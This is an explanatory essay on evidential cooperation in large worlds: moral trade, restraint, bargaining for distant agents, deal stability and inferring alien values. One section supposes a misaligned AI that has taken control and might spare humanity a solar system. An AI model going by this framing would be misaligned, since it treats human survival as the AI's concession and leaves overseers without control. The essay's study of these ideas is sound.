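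There may also be no single good that everyone values. Two people could become classical utilitarians and still disagree about what counts as pleasure, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. The essay compares their chance of agreeing to that of two people picking the same needle from an astronomically large haystack. This is a serious problem if each considers the other's choice nearly worthless, but much less of one if each considers it only somewhat worse, because the model needs people to value the shared good only slightly.

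People might also prefer a less universal good. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values their nation's benefit at 0.01 per unit of resources and consensium at 0.0001. Cooperating with 1 billion fellow nationalists raises the first figure to 10 million, while cooperating with all 10 billion people raises the second to only 1 million, so the nationalist joins the smaller group. A shared goal, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, could even be bad by other people's standards.

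### Suffering and complex ideals

Finnveden applies the same weighing of numbers and correlation to a choice between two altruistic goals. Some people have a complex, distinctly human idea of a good future but think suffering is bad wherever it occurs. He cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written that he prefers beings not to have painful experiences but that the happiness he values highly is more complicated. Many more aliens may share the concern about suffering than the idea of a good future. If so, agents everywhere could gain by putting somewhat more effort into reducing suffering, which nearly all of them would appreciate, and somewhat less into ideals that few others hold.

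To estimate the size of the effect, Finnveden multiplies the number of agents who share a goal, weighted by their power, by their average correlation with the person deciding. If ten times as many agents share the person's concern about suffering as share their complex ideal, but are on average half as correlated with the person, work on suffering becomes five times as valuable relative to work on the complex ideal. Someone who would otherwise consider the complex ideal twice as good a use of resources should then work on suffering instead.

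Both numbers are hypothetical, and the result is sensitive to them. The advantage would disappear if the additional agents were so different that the average correlation fell to a tenth. It would also disappear for anyone who thinks happiness is as simple as pain, because aliens would then be about as likely to care about one as the other. Finnveden calls this only a possible implication of ECL, and says he has thought about it less than any other on his list.

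## Acting, refraining and bargaining for distant values

An agent can also help another by doing something the other thinks right, giving up something the other thinks terrible, or settling a quarrel between people whose values the other shares. People who know each other can already exchange this kind of help. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering and gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight poverty and likes many vegetarian dishes, but usually eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to the poor as long as Paul eats no meat. Paul accepts a small inconvenience and gets several hundred dollars a year sent to a cause he cares about, while Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

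Even direct opponents can make such a trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so both would prefer that the two donations go to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca would then consider the original pair of donations worth the same as a $500 donation to her campaign. Oxfam gets $2,000 under the deal, so she should accept if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

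Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he would not have stopped without the deal. Friends can ask each other, and strangers can put money in escrow, but distant agents can do neither. In ECL, they have to rely on acausal influence. If Victoria sticks to a policy of making such sacrifices, she should expect more agents like Paul to stick to it too.

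ECL also gives some consequentialists a reason to keep their word. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, an agent should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and no reputations are at stake. A consequentialist who reasons evidentially would treat breaking the deal as evidence that similar agents are breaking theirs.

### Refraining from harm

Paul's part of the deal is restraint, which Finnveden also recommends to two groups of longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. Upside-focused longtermists mainly try to bring about very good futures, while downside-focused ones mainly try to prevent terrible ones, usually by reducing suffering. Finnveden argues that each group should avoid acts that benefit its own values but do considerable harm to the other's. He considers the case for cooperation fairly robust here because people in both groups have thought about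 ECL in similar ways.

Restraint can have high leverage. Suppose the upside-focused group could gain 1 from a project that would harm the downside-focused group's values by 20. If it drops the project, it gives up 1 to spare the other group 20, a leverage of 20. Suppose the downside-focused group can also drop a project that would gain it 1 and harm the upside-focused group by 5, a leverage of 5. The product of the two leverages is 100, so in a large world a deal is possible if each side's relative influence is above one tenth.

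Many acts of restraint are all or nothing, though, which makes acceptable terms harder to find. If the two groups are equally large and each must drop its whole project, the upside-focused group gives up 1 and gets back 5 times its relative influence, so it gains only if that influence is above one fifth.

The benefit is also limited to the harm the agent would otherwise have done. Someone who never meant to harm a value system has no restraint to offer it, which gives agents an incentive to start doing harm. Ord imagines a man who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. If distant agents gave credit for this kind of restraint, they would reward people for creating the harm.

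Promoting one's values can be a contest like the one between Finnveden's two factions. If someone who cares unusually strongly about suffering shifts their civilisation's concern towards it and away from nature or happiness, they should expect more agents elsewhere with the opposite leaning to do the reverse. Oesterheld therefore advises against shifting concern away from other cooperators' values, except in a civilisation whose values are far from the cooperators' average, where it may help if all the cooperators pull towards that average. Suppose cooperators on average give suffering 30 percent of the total weight, and one civilisation gives it only 5 percent. A person there who would like it to be 60 percent could reasonably push for 30 percent, but would have reason to stop at that point.

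### Making peace between others

Oesterheld also recommends helping others cooperate. He imagines two groups on Earth that are in conflict and don't take acausal reasoning seriously, but whose values are equally common among cooperators elsewhere. A third person who accepts ECL therefore has reason to care how both groups do, even if she has no personal interest in either.

Suppose the groups face the usual prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The third person should consider the total.

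| | Group 2 cooperates | Group 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Group 1 defects | 3 | 2 |

A peacemaker should encourage cooperation even if she can reach only one group, because each group that cooperates adds 1 to the total. If she persuades only group 1, that group loses 1 and group 2 gains 2. Agents with group 1's values can still gain overall, because similar peacemakers elsewhere will sometimes persuade group 2 instead.

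Oesterheld warns that with different payoffs, a peacemaker who persuades only one side can make things worse. If a lone cooperator got −2 instead of 0, for example, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the total payoff would fall from 2 to 1 when only one group cooperated.

If group 1 adopts ECL and group 2 doesn't, group 1 should also try to maximise the total, so it should cooperate in a single game whatever group 2 does. Unconditional cooperation works less well if they meet repeatedly, because group 2 can keep defecting and getting 3, which keeps the total at 3 each round when it could be 4. Oesterheld suggests that group 1 might have to punish defection to some extent, but he leaves the right strategy for further research.

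### How future AI systems treat other civilisations

People today can't negotiate with distant civilisations, but they may be able to influence AI systems that later deal with them. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden considers misaligned AI, whose values are very different from what its makers intended. Such an AI might meet aliens in space or only infer that distant civilisations exist. Finnveden suggests trying to ensure that it isn't spiteful or unwilling to compromise, and possibly giving it porous values like those Bostrom proposed. A spiteful AI would be a poor partner because it would count other agents' gains as its own losses.

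He also suggests preventing an AI from making bad decisions early on, such as rushing into commitments to gain an advantage over rivals. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before learning that their demands are incompatible. An AI that avoided such commitments would benefit its rivals without giving them anything, and would probably benefit itself too.

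Finnveden guesses that ECL makes efforts of this kind 1.5 to 10 times as important as they would otherwise be. He doesn't estimate how important they would be without ECL. If people had almost no ability to shape these traits in an AI, the efforts might matter very little even after a tenfold increase.

An AI could also show restraint towards the people who made it. Finnveden suggests that an AI might leave humanity a solar system because distant agents care about civilisations like ours. If the AI could settle a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, one solar system would be one part in 10²⁰ of the total. Humans would benefit without themselves having any acausal influence over the AI.

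The AI's full sacrifice could be much larger than one part in 10²⁰. It might have to guard against human interference, and if it needed the Solar System's materials to begin expanding, leaving them alone could delay everything else it wanted to do. Sparing humans would be an especially large sacrifice for an AI that cared mainly about what happened on Earth in the next few years.

### Bargaining for someone who is absent

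An agent might also act as a distant agent's representative by bargaining with someone nearby for an outcome that the distant agent wants. Little writing on ECL discusses this directly. The closest case is Oesterheld's peacemaker, who lobbies one group for the sake of values held elsewhere. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on ECL, the subject is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities. Research on ordinary bargaining covers some of what the writing on ECL leaves out.

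Suppose a helper persuades a local party to make a concession worth 10 units to a distant agent. If the local party loses 1 unit, the concession creates a surplus of 9, but if the party loses 10, the concession only transfers value. This assumes that a unit counts equally for both parties, which requires some agreed way of comparing their values, such as the weights in a compromise utility function.

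Bargaining also takes effort from the helper, so a policy of fighting hard for absent agents would leave everyone worse off if it produced only transfers. Suppose helpers everywhere follow this policy and lose 1 unit each time they bargain, and every value system is equally often the helper, the local party and the absent beneficiary. If the local party loses 10 and the beneficiary gains 10, each value system has a net loss of 1 for every three encounters. If the local party loses only 1 and the beneficiary still gains 10, each value system gains 8 instead.

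A local party's losses can matter to a helper even if that party rejects ECL. Oesterheld argues that ECL gives an agent reason to benefit only the values of other cooperators, but cooperators elsewhere may share the local party's values, as in the peacemaking example, and they would count the concession as a loss. Even if none of them did, Oesterheld thinks many distant agents probably care whether others get what they want, at least when those others are innocent and able to reciprocate.

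A helper can also offer the local party something in return for the concession. Suppose she gives up 2 units to provide something worth 3 to the local party, which then gives up 1 to make the concession. The local party gains 2 overall and the distant agent gains 10, so the helper's leverage is 10/2 = 5. If the same sacrifice could have produced only 4 units for the distant agent directly, her leverage without bargaining would have been 2. Representation can therefore add real gains when the local party can provide something that the helper can't easily make herself.

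The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's parliamentary model of moral uncertainty is one way to decide what a representative should ask for. A person unsure which moral theory is correct imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates then bargain and vote on what to do. A helper could similarly imagine delegates for the distant values, with seats in proportion to the weight each value should have. The delegates for a value with 5 percent of the seats might give way on nineteen questions they barely care about in return for support on the one they care about most.

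This resembles Finnveden's advice to people who have several values, only some of them universe-wide. He offers his conclusions about ECL as advice on what the universe-wide part should bargain for within the person. The comparison with moral uncertainty fails in one respect. Ord points out that people who trade have a default, what they would do without a deal, but that moral uncertainty has no equivalent. Unlike a real local party, an imaginary delegate therefore has no obvious level below which it should refuse an offer.

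### Instructions that make nobody worse off

A representative who misjudges the distant agent's interests could accept bad terms. Some bargaining methods reduce this risk by changing only what happens when negotiations go wrong. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies players who each leave a game to a trusted representative. The players can jointly tell their representatives to use only some of the available strategies and to value outcomes differently from the players themselves. They aim for a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every player at least as well off, however the representatives would have played without it.

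Suppose two players send representatives to bargain over a territory worth 10. If only one representative demands it, that side gets 10. If both yield, they split it, and if both demand it, they fight and each side loses 20. The players could tell their representatives to settle any clash with a mock battle in which each side loses 1, but to make their demands as if each would still lose 20. The representatives then have no more reason to demand the territory than before, so the only change is that each side loses 1 instead of 20 in a clash. The players benefit without agreeing on who deserves the territory or how likely a clash was.

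The guarantee relies on the representatives treating the revised game like the original one. It would fail if they became more willing to clash because a mock battle is less terrible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) defines the idea more broadly, as a change to everyone's strategies that necessarily makes all the players better off.

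A distant agent can't instruct anyone, so the helper would have to work out which changes that agent would approve of. This is easier for a safe Pareto improvement than for a compromise over the territory, because the helper doesn't need to decide how much the distant agent should give up. Enforcement is harder, because the distant agent could not directly check a promise made to it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check by watching how the game is played, including disarmament, in which players commit not to take certain actions. Local parties could use disarmament to avoid a destructive fight, and a distant agent could benefit if it cared about the outcome.

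A powerful helper might be able to choose the rules of the local negotiation. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) consider someone who decides which game a group will play and wants to favour one player, the whole group or their own preferences. A game may have several equilibria, which are outcomes where no player gains by changing strategy alone, so it can be unclear which game will turn out better. A helper who changes the rules to favour a distant agent faces the same uncertainty.

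### When a representative is redundant

A distant agent may already have acausal influence over the local party. If the local party accepts ECL and knows what the distant agent wants, it may make the concession without being asked, in which case the helper's request adds nothing.

Let *q* be the probability that the local party would have made the concession anyway. If the surplus is 9 units and the helper gives up 1 unit to bargain, the helper improves the expected total only if 9 × (1 − *q*) > 1, or *q* < 8/9. Several helpers can also waste effort on the same concession. If ten of them each give up 1 unit to win it, they turn a surplus of 9 into a loss of 1.

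A representative could do harm if the local party is already maximising a compromise utility function, because the representative would be counting the distant agent's interests a second time. The local party will already have made every concession from which others gain more than it loses, according to the agreed weights. Any further concession the representative wins will produce a net loss. For example, the distant agent might gain 8 while the local party loses 10.

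Representation is most useful when the local party rejects acausal reasoning but is open to ordinary bargaining. It can also help when the local party accepts ECL but thinks its choices are only weakly correlated with the distant agent's. ECL alone may not justify a concession that loses the local party 1 unit of value, but the party would still make it in return for something worth 3. A helper who knows more than the local party about the distant agent's values might only need to point out the opportunity.

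### When a deal harms someone else

A deal can benefit everyone who makes it and still harm others. Finnveden illustrates this with three players, *i*, *j* and *k*, who each have a button. Player *i*'s button takes $1 from both *i* and *k* and gives $3 to *j*. Player *j*'s takes $1 from both *j* and *k* and gives $3 to *i*. Player *k*'s takes $1 from *k* and gives $1 to each of the others.

| Who presses | *i* | *j* | *k* | Total |
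|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| *i* and *j* | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

The players can also transfer money. If all three press, they could share the $3 equally, and everyone would be better off than if nobody pressed. But *i* and *j* can get $2 each without *k*. Keeping them at $2 each and bringing *k* back to zero would take $4, and the group has only $3. So under any deal among all three, either *i* or *j* would do better to leave *k* out, or *k* would prefer that nobody cooperated.

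Player *k* might still take part to reduce its own loss. If *i* and *j* will press their buttons whatever *k* does, then *k* might press too and hope to receive $1.50 in return. That would leave *k* with −$1.50 instead of −$2, and *i* and *j* with $2.25 each. Finnveden isn't sure this would be reasonable, because his procedure for finding deals compares cooperating with a situation in which the others probably don't cooperate either, which *k* would much prefer.

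The conflict is less serious if the players change places. If each value system is equally often in the positions of *i*, *j* and *k*, it gains an average of $1 per game when all three press, about $0.67 when only *i* and *j* do, and nothing when nobody does. Everyone then has reason to support pressing all the buttons. This average gives no such reason to a value system that is nearly always in *k*'s position.

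Making peace can also harm third parties. Oesterheld considers that a nuclear war might leave survivors used to violence, whose descendants would care little about violence towards animals, criminals or the poor. If many distant agents wanted societies organised around such values, peace between nuclear powers would harm those agents. He doesn't find this plausible, because it depends on a fragile series of assumptions. He also expects a catastrophe to make people more tribal, and distant cooperators have less reason to support tribal values.

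Ord acknowledges that moral trades can make things worse by the standards of people who aren't involved. But he thinks it very unlikely that the harms would outweigh the benefits if people of all views took part, since many trades would also please outsiders. Even if total benefits exceed total harms, some value systems might lose so much that their holders would have no reason to join.

### Whether everyone would stay in one deal

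Treutlein studies this problem using coalitional stability. A deal is stable if no group of participants could all do better by leaving and making a separate deal. His example of what can go wrong has three players and the following payoffs. Player 3 always pursues its own goals.

| What players 1 and 2 do | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues its own goals | 5 | 5 | 15 |
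| Both pursue a goal they share | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Both choose an option that includes player 3 | 6 | 6 | 17 |

If nobody cooperates, the payoffs are 5, 5 and 15. The option that includes player 3 is better for all three players than not cooperating, but players 1 and 2 prefer to pursue their shared goal and get 8 each. Player 3, who benefited when they pursued separate goals, then gets only 5. No available outcome gives players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15, so no deal that gives everyone at least their payoff without cooperation can be stable here.

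A deal can also be unstable even if no one has been harmed. In another of Treutlein's games, each player gets 3 by acting alone. Players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by cooperating with each other, which leaves player 3 with 3. They can also do a lot for player 3, who can do little for them in return. The Nash bargaining solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. This deal is unstable because players 1 and 2 would each get more by cooperating without player 3. The outcome 5, 5 and 3 is stable, and player 3 gets the same as it would by acting alone.

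Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists if utilities are sums of separate contributions from each region and if the agents outside a group that leaves may make their own efficient compromises, but not threats. The result depends on what the group should expect from these outsiders. If it can expect them to go on pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable outcome, as in the game with payoffs of 5, 5 and 15. Leaving is less attractive if the group has to allow for the outsiders making whichever efficient compromise is worst for it. Treutlein doesn't settle which stable outcome distant agents should choose.

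### What counts as having no deal

The parties measure their gains from a disagreement point, and the obvious choice is the outcome if everyone pursued their own values. In the game with payoffs of 5, 5 and 15, however, player 3's baseline would then be 15, which the other two can take away by cooperating with each other.

Treutlein suggests setting each player's disagreement payoff to the most that player can secure when everyone else makes the efficient compromises that are worst for it. In his own example, this would give each player a disagreement payoff of 5, and the Nash solution would then give payoffs of 7, 7 and 11. This doesn't solve the problem, because players 1 and 2 could still get 8 each without player 3. He notes that the Nash solution is sure to be stable if the disagreement point is itself stable. A disagreement point of 8, 8 and 5 would meet this condition, but player 3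 would have to accept 5 instead of the 15 it had when nobody cooperated.

Another possibility is to let agents improve their positions through threats. In one of Treutlein's games, two players get 3 each without cooperating. One can threaten an action that would leave the other with −3 and itself with 2. If they bargain from there, the Nash solution gives 4.75 to the player who made the threat and 2.5 to the other, which is less than the 3 that player would get without cooperation.

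Treutlein thinks rational agents can reasonably refuse to give in to such coercion, and he expects threats to matter less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, though he isn't certain. Refusing also removes the incentive for the man in Ord's example, who starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. An agent then gets credit for restraint only if it gives up something it would have done for its own purposes.

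## Knowing what distant agents want, and whether their choices match one's own

In Finnveden's example, Alice can make staples for Bob because she knows that he wants staples. Real agents would have to work out what distant strangers want without being able to ask them. They would also have to judge whether making staples in one region is the same choice as making paperclips in another, since otherwise the first act gives no evidence of the second. Even help with very high leverage can fail if they get either of these wrong.

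### Inferring values from Earth

Oesterheld proposes two ways to learn what other cooperators value. People can study the few humans who already accept ECL, and humans in general, assuming that cooperators resemble the civilisations they come from. They can also study the processes that shape values, such as biological evolution, cultural evolution and the transition to advanced AI, and predict what these would produce elsewhere. Prediction alone would probably be too difficult, so he suggests starting from a human value and asking whether evolution would tend to favour it on other planets. He warns that it is easy to invent a story that makes any human custom look universal.

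Only some of a person's values matter for cooperation with distant agents. Someone may want cannabis to be legal and still be uneasy if their own daughter smokes it. Distant agents' wishes about our region resemble the first attitude, which Oesterheld calls a far value. According to psychologists, people think about distant things more abstractly and focus mainly on their central features, so he expects far values to be simpler and easier to satisfy. He cites experiments in which Bain and colleagues asked people how changes such as legal cannabis or action on climate change would affect society in 2050. People reliably supported a policy if they thought it would make future people more caring and moral, while their expectations about wealth, technology or crime mattered much less.

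If aliens are similar, a good way to help them would be to make one's own civilisation more benevolent. But the participants in these experiments were humans answering questions about Earth a few decades ahead, so their answers are weak evidence about what aliens want in a universe they will never see. Humans may also be unrepresentative of the cooperators. Oesterheld notes that most cooperators could be AI systems or computer emulations of brains, and an AI that acquired its goals by accident might want almost anything.

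A helper must also decide whether to satisfy agents' actual preferences or the ones they would have if they knew more. In Oesterheld's example, a thirsty woman asks to drink from Steve's glass because she doesn't know the water is poisoned. Steve should refuse, because she would not want the water if she knew. But this reasoning is easy to abuse. Oesterheld suspects that many people who want to preserve nature would change their minds if they learned how much wild animals suffer. He imagines environmentalists deciding that he would come to love nature if he spent more time contemplating it, and spreading wilderness to other planets for his benefit. An agent that corrects other people's values towards its own should expect similar agents to do the same to it.

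### What simulation could add

If future civilisations simulate other universes, as Stein-Perlman recommends, they could discover values that no one on Earth has thought of and learn which are common. Getting a representative sample would be difficult, though. String theory may allow something like 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations of physical constants, and a small change in the constants or starting conditions could change which creatures evolve.

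Observing creatures is also not enough to determine what they want. Oesterheld points out that even a complete model of an agent would not solve this problem, because evolution produces separate preferences for separate purposes, which may not be coherent together. Humans, for example, can observe one another closely and still disagree about what would be good for them.

A simulation can also reveal too much. If it shows whether a particular civilisation cooperates, the simulator's own choice is no longer evidence about what that civilisation will do. An agent that relies on such evidence would be safest simulating what others value but not how they decide whether to cooperate, if the two can be separated.

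### How close a guess has to be

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, so leaving out one apparently minor part could ruin the result. An AI that knew everything about human values except that people get bored might replay a single perfect experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, a helper who knows them only roughly could devote a galaxy to satisfying them and produce nothing the aliens want.

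Oesterheld thinks values are fragile, but less so than Yudkowsky claims. He would consider a repetitive world boring but much better than one full of suffering. He also thinks cooperators have an easier task than people who want to give an AI human values, because those people have to get one particular set of values right, while a cooperator only has to benefit some cooperators, no matter which.

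How much this helps depends on how values are distributed. A slightly wrong guess about what others value benefits nobody if values form a few tight clusters, but it benefits a slightly different group from the one intended if they are spread continuously over a region. Oesterheld leans towards the continuous picture. On Earth, many people follow the Bible and many follow the Quran, while few hold a mixture of the two, but he thinks the same ideas could easily have ended up in different combinations. In a large enough multiverse, those mixtures may be as common as the religions we know. This is plausible for values that arise from cultures like ours, but it gives little reason to expect the same of AI systems' goals.

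### General and specific help

A helper who is unsure what others want can choose something that many agents would probably appreciate, such as keeping options open. For example, a civilisation might leave some of its galaxies unused until it knows more, or avoid destroying things it could never recreate. This requires little knowledge of what others want, but each recipient may gain only modestly. A more specific good can be far more valuable to the agents who want it, but it is worthless if no agent does.

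Suppose a specific good has a leverage of 6 if the helper guesses correctly, which has a 20 percent chance, and otherwise benefits nobody. General help has a leverage of only 1.5 but a 90 percent chance of being useful.

| | Leverage if the guess is right | Chance of being right | Expected leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific good | 6 | 20% | 1.2 |
| General help | 1.5 | 90% | 1.35 |

General help is slightly better here, but the specific good would be better if its chance of success rose above 22.5 percent. Neither option makes cooperation easy, because if both sides face these odds in a large world, relative influence has to be above 0.83 for the specific good and above 0.74 for general help.

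Better information would lower the required relative influence far more for the specific good than for general help. If both sides knew exactly what to make, the threshold would fall to 0.17, while perfect information about general help would lower its threshold only to 0.67. If one side knows exactly what to make and the other still has a 20 percent chance of getting it right, the product of their expected leverages is 6 × 1.2 = 7.2, so a relative influence of about 0.37 on each side would be enough. Poorly informed agents could therefore make deals with well-informed ones if their choices are sufficiently correlated.

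The result also depends on what happens after a wrong guess. Suppose half of all wrong guesses please some other cooperator half as much as a right guess would, as they might if values are spread continuously. The expected leverage of the specific good then doubles to 2.4, well above that of general help. But if every wrong guess harms someone by as much as the helper gives up, the expected leverage falls to 0.4, and the helper would do better to make nothing.

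These limits matter most for specialisation and for porous values such as the wish for a particular cookie, where the helper must identify one product out of a vast number. Very high leverage can make up for this: at a leverage of a million, a one in a hundred thousand chance of being right still gives an expected leverage of 10. A joint good is safer, because being wrong about what one group of recipients wants doesn't reduce the benefits to the others. When an agent shares control with people in its own region or refrains from harming a cause they support, it can ask them what they want.

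Keeping options open still depends to some extent on knowing what distant agents want. Unused galaxies benefit those agents only if someone eventually uses the galaxies for something they value. The helper has postponed guessing what that is, and has to rely on whoever guesses later.

### Help that runs in a circle

Even an agent with perfect knowledge has to work out what its choice to help is evidence of. Suppose A, B and C reason almost identically, but each has a different opportunity to help, and none can repay the person who helps them. If A claps, she loses $1 and B gains $3. If B whistles, he loses $1 and C gains $3. If C stamps, he loses $1 and A gains $3.

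A can think of her choice as giving or keeping, rather than as clapping or staying still, and C faces that choice too. Since the two reason alike, her decision to give is evidence that C will give, which for C means stamping. This connection is hard to see if she thinks only about clapping and stamping. If her decision raises the probability that C gives by *v*, she expects to gain 3 × *v* − 1, so she should clap if *v* is above one third. Whether B whistles has no effect on her.

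Oesterheld describes a larger circle in which six participants can each take $2 or give $5 to the next person on a list. A participant should give if doing so makes the previous person more than 40 percentage points more likely to give, however long the circle is. In ordinary repeated cooperation, length would matter a great deal, because a participant's generosity would have to pass through all the others before returning, and any one of them could stop it by not giving.

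Cooperation can also work if the participants form a line instead of a circle, so that each can help only the next. If they don't know their positions, they should reason as before, because each probably has someone before them who is making the same choice. If they do know, the first participant has nobody to help them and keeps the $2. The second can foresee this and does the same, as does everyone after them. Oesterheld concludes that it would be better to commit to giving before learning one's position. Without that commitment, a civilisation that discovered it was the most powerful of all might have no reason to help the rest.

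An agent therefore does not have to identify the particular strangers who can help it, and can instead help whomever it understands best. Oesterheld even sees reason to help cooperators in very simple universes who have never suspected that other universes exist, and who therefore help only one another. Agents in complex universes probably overlook some value systems too, and would like agents with those values to help them anyway. He would exclude only non-cooperators, because an agent that adopts a narrower rule gains evidence that similar agents are adopting rules that exclude it.

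### Matching a procedure instead of an act

When everyone handles dollars, their choices are easy to describe as "give" or "keep". It is less clear what restraint towards a neighbour has in common with filling a galaxy with diamonds. Finnveden's solution, as when Alice and Bob had unequal options, is to treat choosing how to decide as an action. Agents can then make the same choice by resolving to be more inclined to help other value systems, or to avoid doing them great harm, even if they behave differently as a result.

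He also extends Alice and Bob's procedure to everyone who is deciding what to do. An agent looks for a joint policy that assigns each of them an action, and from which each expects to gain given their own beliefs about influence. The policy should divide the gains fairly, achieve all the possible gains and be easy to agree on without discussion. It should also either stand out as the natural choice or still work if others arrive at a slightly different policy.

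This description doesn't mention paperclips, staples or the agent's location. Finnveden thinks this makes it plausible that one agent's decision to follow the procedure is closely analogous to another's, and that influence is therefore high enough for the procedure to recommend cooperation.

He lists several problems with this. The agents would be making wild guesses about each other's beliefs, and about each other's beliefs about those beliefs. People can only approximate the procedure. It is unclear whether a rough, good-faith attempt is evidence that far more sophisticated agents are following a refined version, especially since those agents might change the procedure a lot on reflection. He also thinks the procedure gives the wrong answer in his game with three buttons. It predicts that all three players will end up with more than nothing, although two of them would do better to leave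 out the third.

CLR lists differences that could also weaken the match between agents' choices. Value systems differ in how common they are, how well others know them and how easily others can benefit them. Their supporters differ in how much they would have to change their plans. Agents who differ in these ways may have different reasons for choices that look alike when described abstractly.

### The view that influence is fragile

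Some people doubt that one's choices match those of many agents beyond near-copies. On this view, two agents who accept the same decision theory may still have little influence over each other, because a slightly different situation, or a mood that biases their reasoning, is enough to make them choose differently. Near-copies mostly share one's values, so there would be hardly anyone with different values to trade with.

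A less severe version limits influence to agents who think about acausal influence. Someone who gives to charity out of kindness may be deciding the way many other kind people do. But once she gives because of what her gift suggests about others, she is reasoning differently from most of them. The only influence she can use deliberately comes from this new reasoning, and it probably extends only to agents who reason the same way.

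Oesterheld accepts that most agents' choices may not be correlated with ours, but he doubts that the correlation is limited to close copies of us. A decision theory can serve almost any goals, so he thinks agents who share one could be correlated despite their other differences. He admits that no agreed formal theory settles the matter. He also argues that weak influence can be enough. Even if 99.99 percent of agents are uncorrelated with us, a billion others might remain. If our cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

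The large number alone doesn't resolve the objection, because the same choice also leads more agents who share one's values to make concessions. Suppose an agent has an influence of 1 over its near-copies, who make up one in a thousand of the agents who share its values, and an influence of 0.0005 over everyone else. Its average influence over those who share its values is about 0.0015, so its relative influence is one third. If the other side is in the same position, each needs an expected leverage above 3. The specific good in the table would qualify only if the helper had a better than even chance of guessing correctly, and general help would never qualify. If influence over everyone except near-copies were zero, no amount of leverage would be enough.

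Another worry is that some distant agents might tend to do the opposite of what one does, in which case cooperating would make it less likely that they help. Oesterheld finds this implausible. Most people who learned that a randomly chosen agent cooperates would raise their estimate of how many others do, if only slightly. There is also a limit to how common such opposition can be, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

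### Simple rules

Values and influence are too uncertain for anyone today to calculate a compromise utility function for the whole multiverse. In *Cooperation heuristics*, the CLR post that introduced the Straightforwardists and Complicatedists, Gloor (2018) recommends using simple rules that approximate one. His basic example is to advance other cooperators' values when a small sacrifice would help them considerably, and to avoid harming those values for a small gain. The rule requires no theory of alien psychology and would be sensible even if ECL were mistaken. But it is vague, and CLR acknowledges that it would produce far less than the greatest possible gains.

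Agents in different situations can do quite different things and still make matching choices, but only if they are really following the same rule. CLR calls it "superrationalizing" when people think they are following one rule while another guides their behaviour. For example, Straightforwardists, whose priorities are popular, might decide that a crude search for widely supported projects is good enough and assume that everyone else will search just as crudely. But they accept a crude search only because it suits their own values. Complicatedists don't have that reason, so they won't do the same. To catch this mistake, Oesterheld suggests asking whether cooperators with other values would plausibly have reached the same decision.

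An earlier draft from CLR describes a practical routine. People would consider only value systems found on Earth and weight each by the number and influence of its supporters who are interested in ECL. They would then even out the weights somewhat to allow for historical accidents. They would ask supporters what helps them most. They might also spend an hour every month on a randomly chosen value system, because a little attention to a neglected one may achieve a lot.

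The draft defends helping only familiar values on the grounds that doing so is evidence that alien civilisations help the values they know. A helper who must consider three hundred value systems instead of three also needs much more time and has to divide its attention among them. But if every civilisation helped only familiar values, a value system would receive help only where someone already knew of it. This would suit utilitarians, whose ideas are simple enough to arise in many places, but would do little for people with unusual or local values. The draft expects biases in carrying out the routine to be as likely to favour any given value system as to disfavour it. That seems optimistic, because everyone who uses the routine will understand familiar values better than unfamiliar ones.

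### Leaving specific help to successors

Simple rules may suit people who know little about what distant agents want, but their descendants could know much more. Oesterheld therefore considers it especially important to ensure that humanity's successors, including any superintelligent AI, reason well about decision theory and cooperate with distant agents. People today would not need to work out what those agents want if they could influence someone who will.

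Suppose a successor would have an 80 percent chance of choosing the right specific good, and therefore an expected leverage of 4.8. Someone who could provide general help now, with an expected leverage of 1.35, should save the resources instead if there is more than a 28 percent chance that such a successor will receive them and use them for this purpose. The threshold is lower if the resources grow in the meantime, and higher if the opportunity to help might disappear.

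Deferring also makes the choices of young civilisations easier to match. They may have very different opportunities and know almost nothing about each other's values, but each can decide whether to prepare its successors to cooperate. If one civilisation prepares its successors, this is evidence that others at the same stage are doing the same. Those successors may be able to provide help that none of the young civilisations could provide now.

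The successors might not want to carry out the plan. They will have different values from their makers if the makers fail to pass theirs on, and greater knowledge could remove their reason to cooperate, as it does for the participants who learn their places in the line. Oesterheld proposes that cooperators commit before they learn such things. An AI might be able to make such a commitment reliably, but CLR doubts that humans can.

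## How the kinds of help compare in expected value

A helper who has worked out what distant agents want still has to choose how to help them, and the large-world condition can be used to compare the options. Suppose two kinds of agent are equally common and each has a relative influence of one half. Then a deal exists only if the product of their leverages is greater than 4.

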